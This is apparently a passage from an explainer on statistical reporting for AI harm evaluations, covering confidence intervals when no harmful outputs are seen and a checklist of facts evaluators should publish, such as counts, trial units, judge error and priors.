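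To show that two models are about equally safe, an evaluator has to choose a margin before the test and then check that the whole interval lies inside it. If neither model produces a harmful output on $n$ prompts, the rule of three roughly applies, and the 95% interval for the difference under uniform priors is about $-3/n$ to $+3/n$. With 40 prompts per model, the evaluator can conclude only that the harm rates are within about seven points of each other. Showing that they are within one point takes about 300 prompts per model, with no harmful outputs from either.

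### What should an evaluator publish?

Readers can recompute an interval, or replace its assumptions with their own, if the evaluator publishes a few facts about the test. Here is what that might look like for the running example:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | Model A: 4 harmful in 40. Model B: 0 in 40 |
| Unit of trial | One output per prompt, with no shared templates |
| Joint outcomes, if prompts were shared | Both harmful: 0. Only A: 4. Only B: 0. Neither: 36 |
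| Selection of prompts | Written before testing, none discarded, number fixed at 40 |
| Judge error | Caught 8 of 10 harmful outputs and passed 38 of 40 harmless ones, with counts for each model |
| Prior | Independent Beta(1,1) for each harm rate, chosen before testing |
| Effective number of draws | 20,000 at the 2.5th percentile of the difference |

Official guidance doesn't yet provide such a list for red-teaming. NAAIMES leaves out even automated refusal tests, the kind most like this example. Kaur proposes a longer template for clean results, which also includes the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, fixed in advance. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

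A count is of little use unless the reader knows what was treated as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But the developers sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses.

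When prompts are related or repeated, the evaluator should publish the original counts along with the correlation or the effective number of prompts. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly and advises against putting an effective number into an exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

Joint outcomes matter because, once both models have failed, their failure totals don't determine how many prompts they both failed on. Siu and colleagues publish the number of prompts that only each model failed on for every comparison, so readers can rerun the tests.

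The test report should explain how the prompts were selected: the number of candidates, the rule for keeping them, the models they were screened on, and the rule for stopping. For judge errors, it should include raw calibration counts instead of a single accuracy figure.

The prior belongs on the list because it can change the conclusion when a test finds no harmful outputs. An evaluator who uses an informative prior should also publish the data behind it and the interval under a default prior.

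The effective number of draws shows whether simulation error could have changed the conclusion. Evaluators should calculate it for the percentile that marks the end of the interval nearest zero, not for the mean. If they also publish the code and random seed, others can reproduce the interval exactly.
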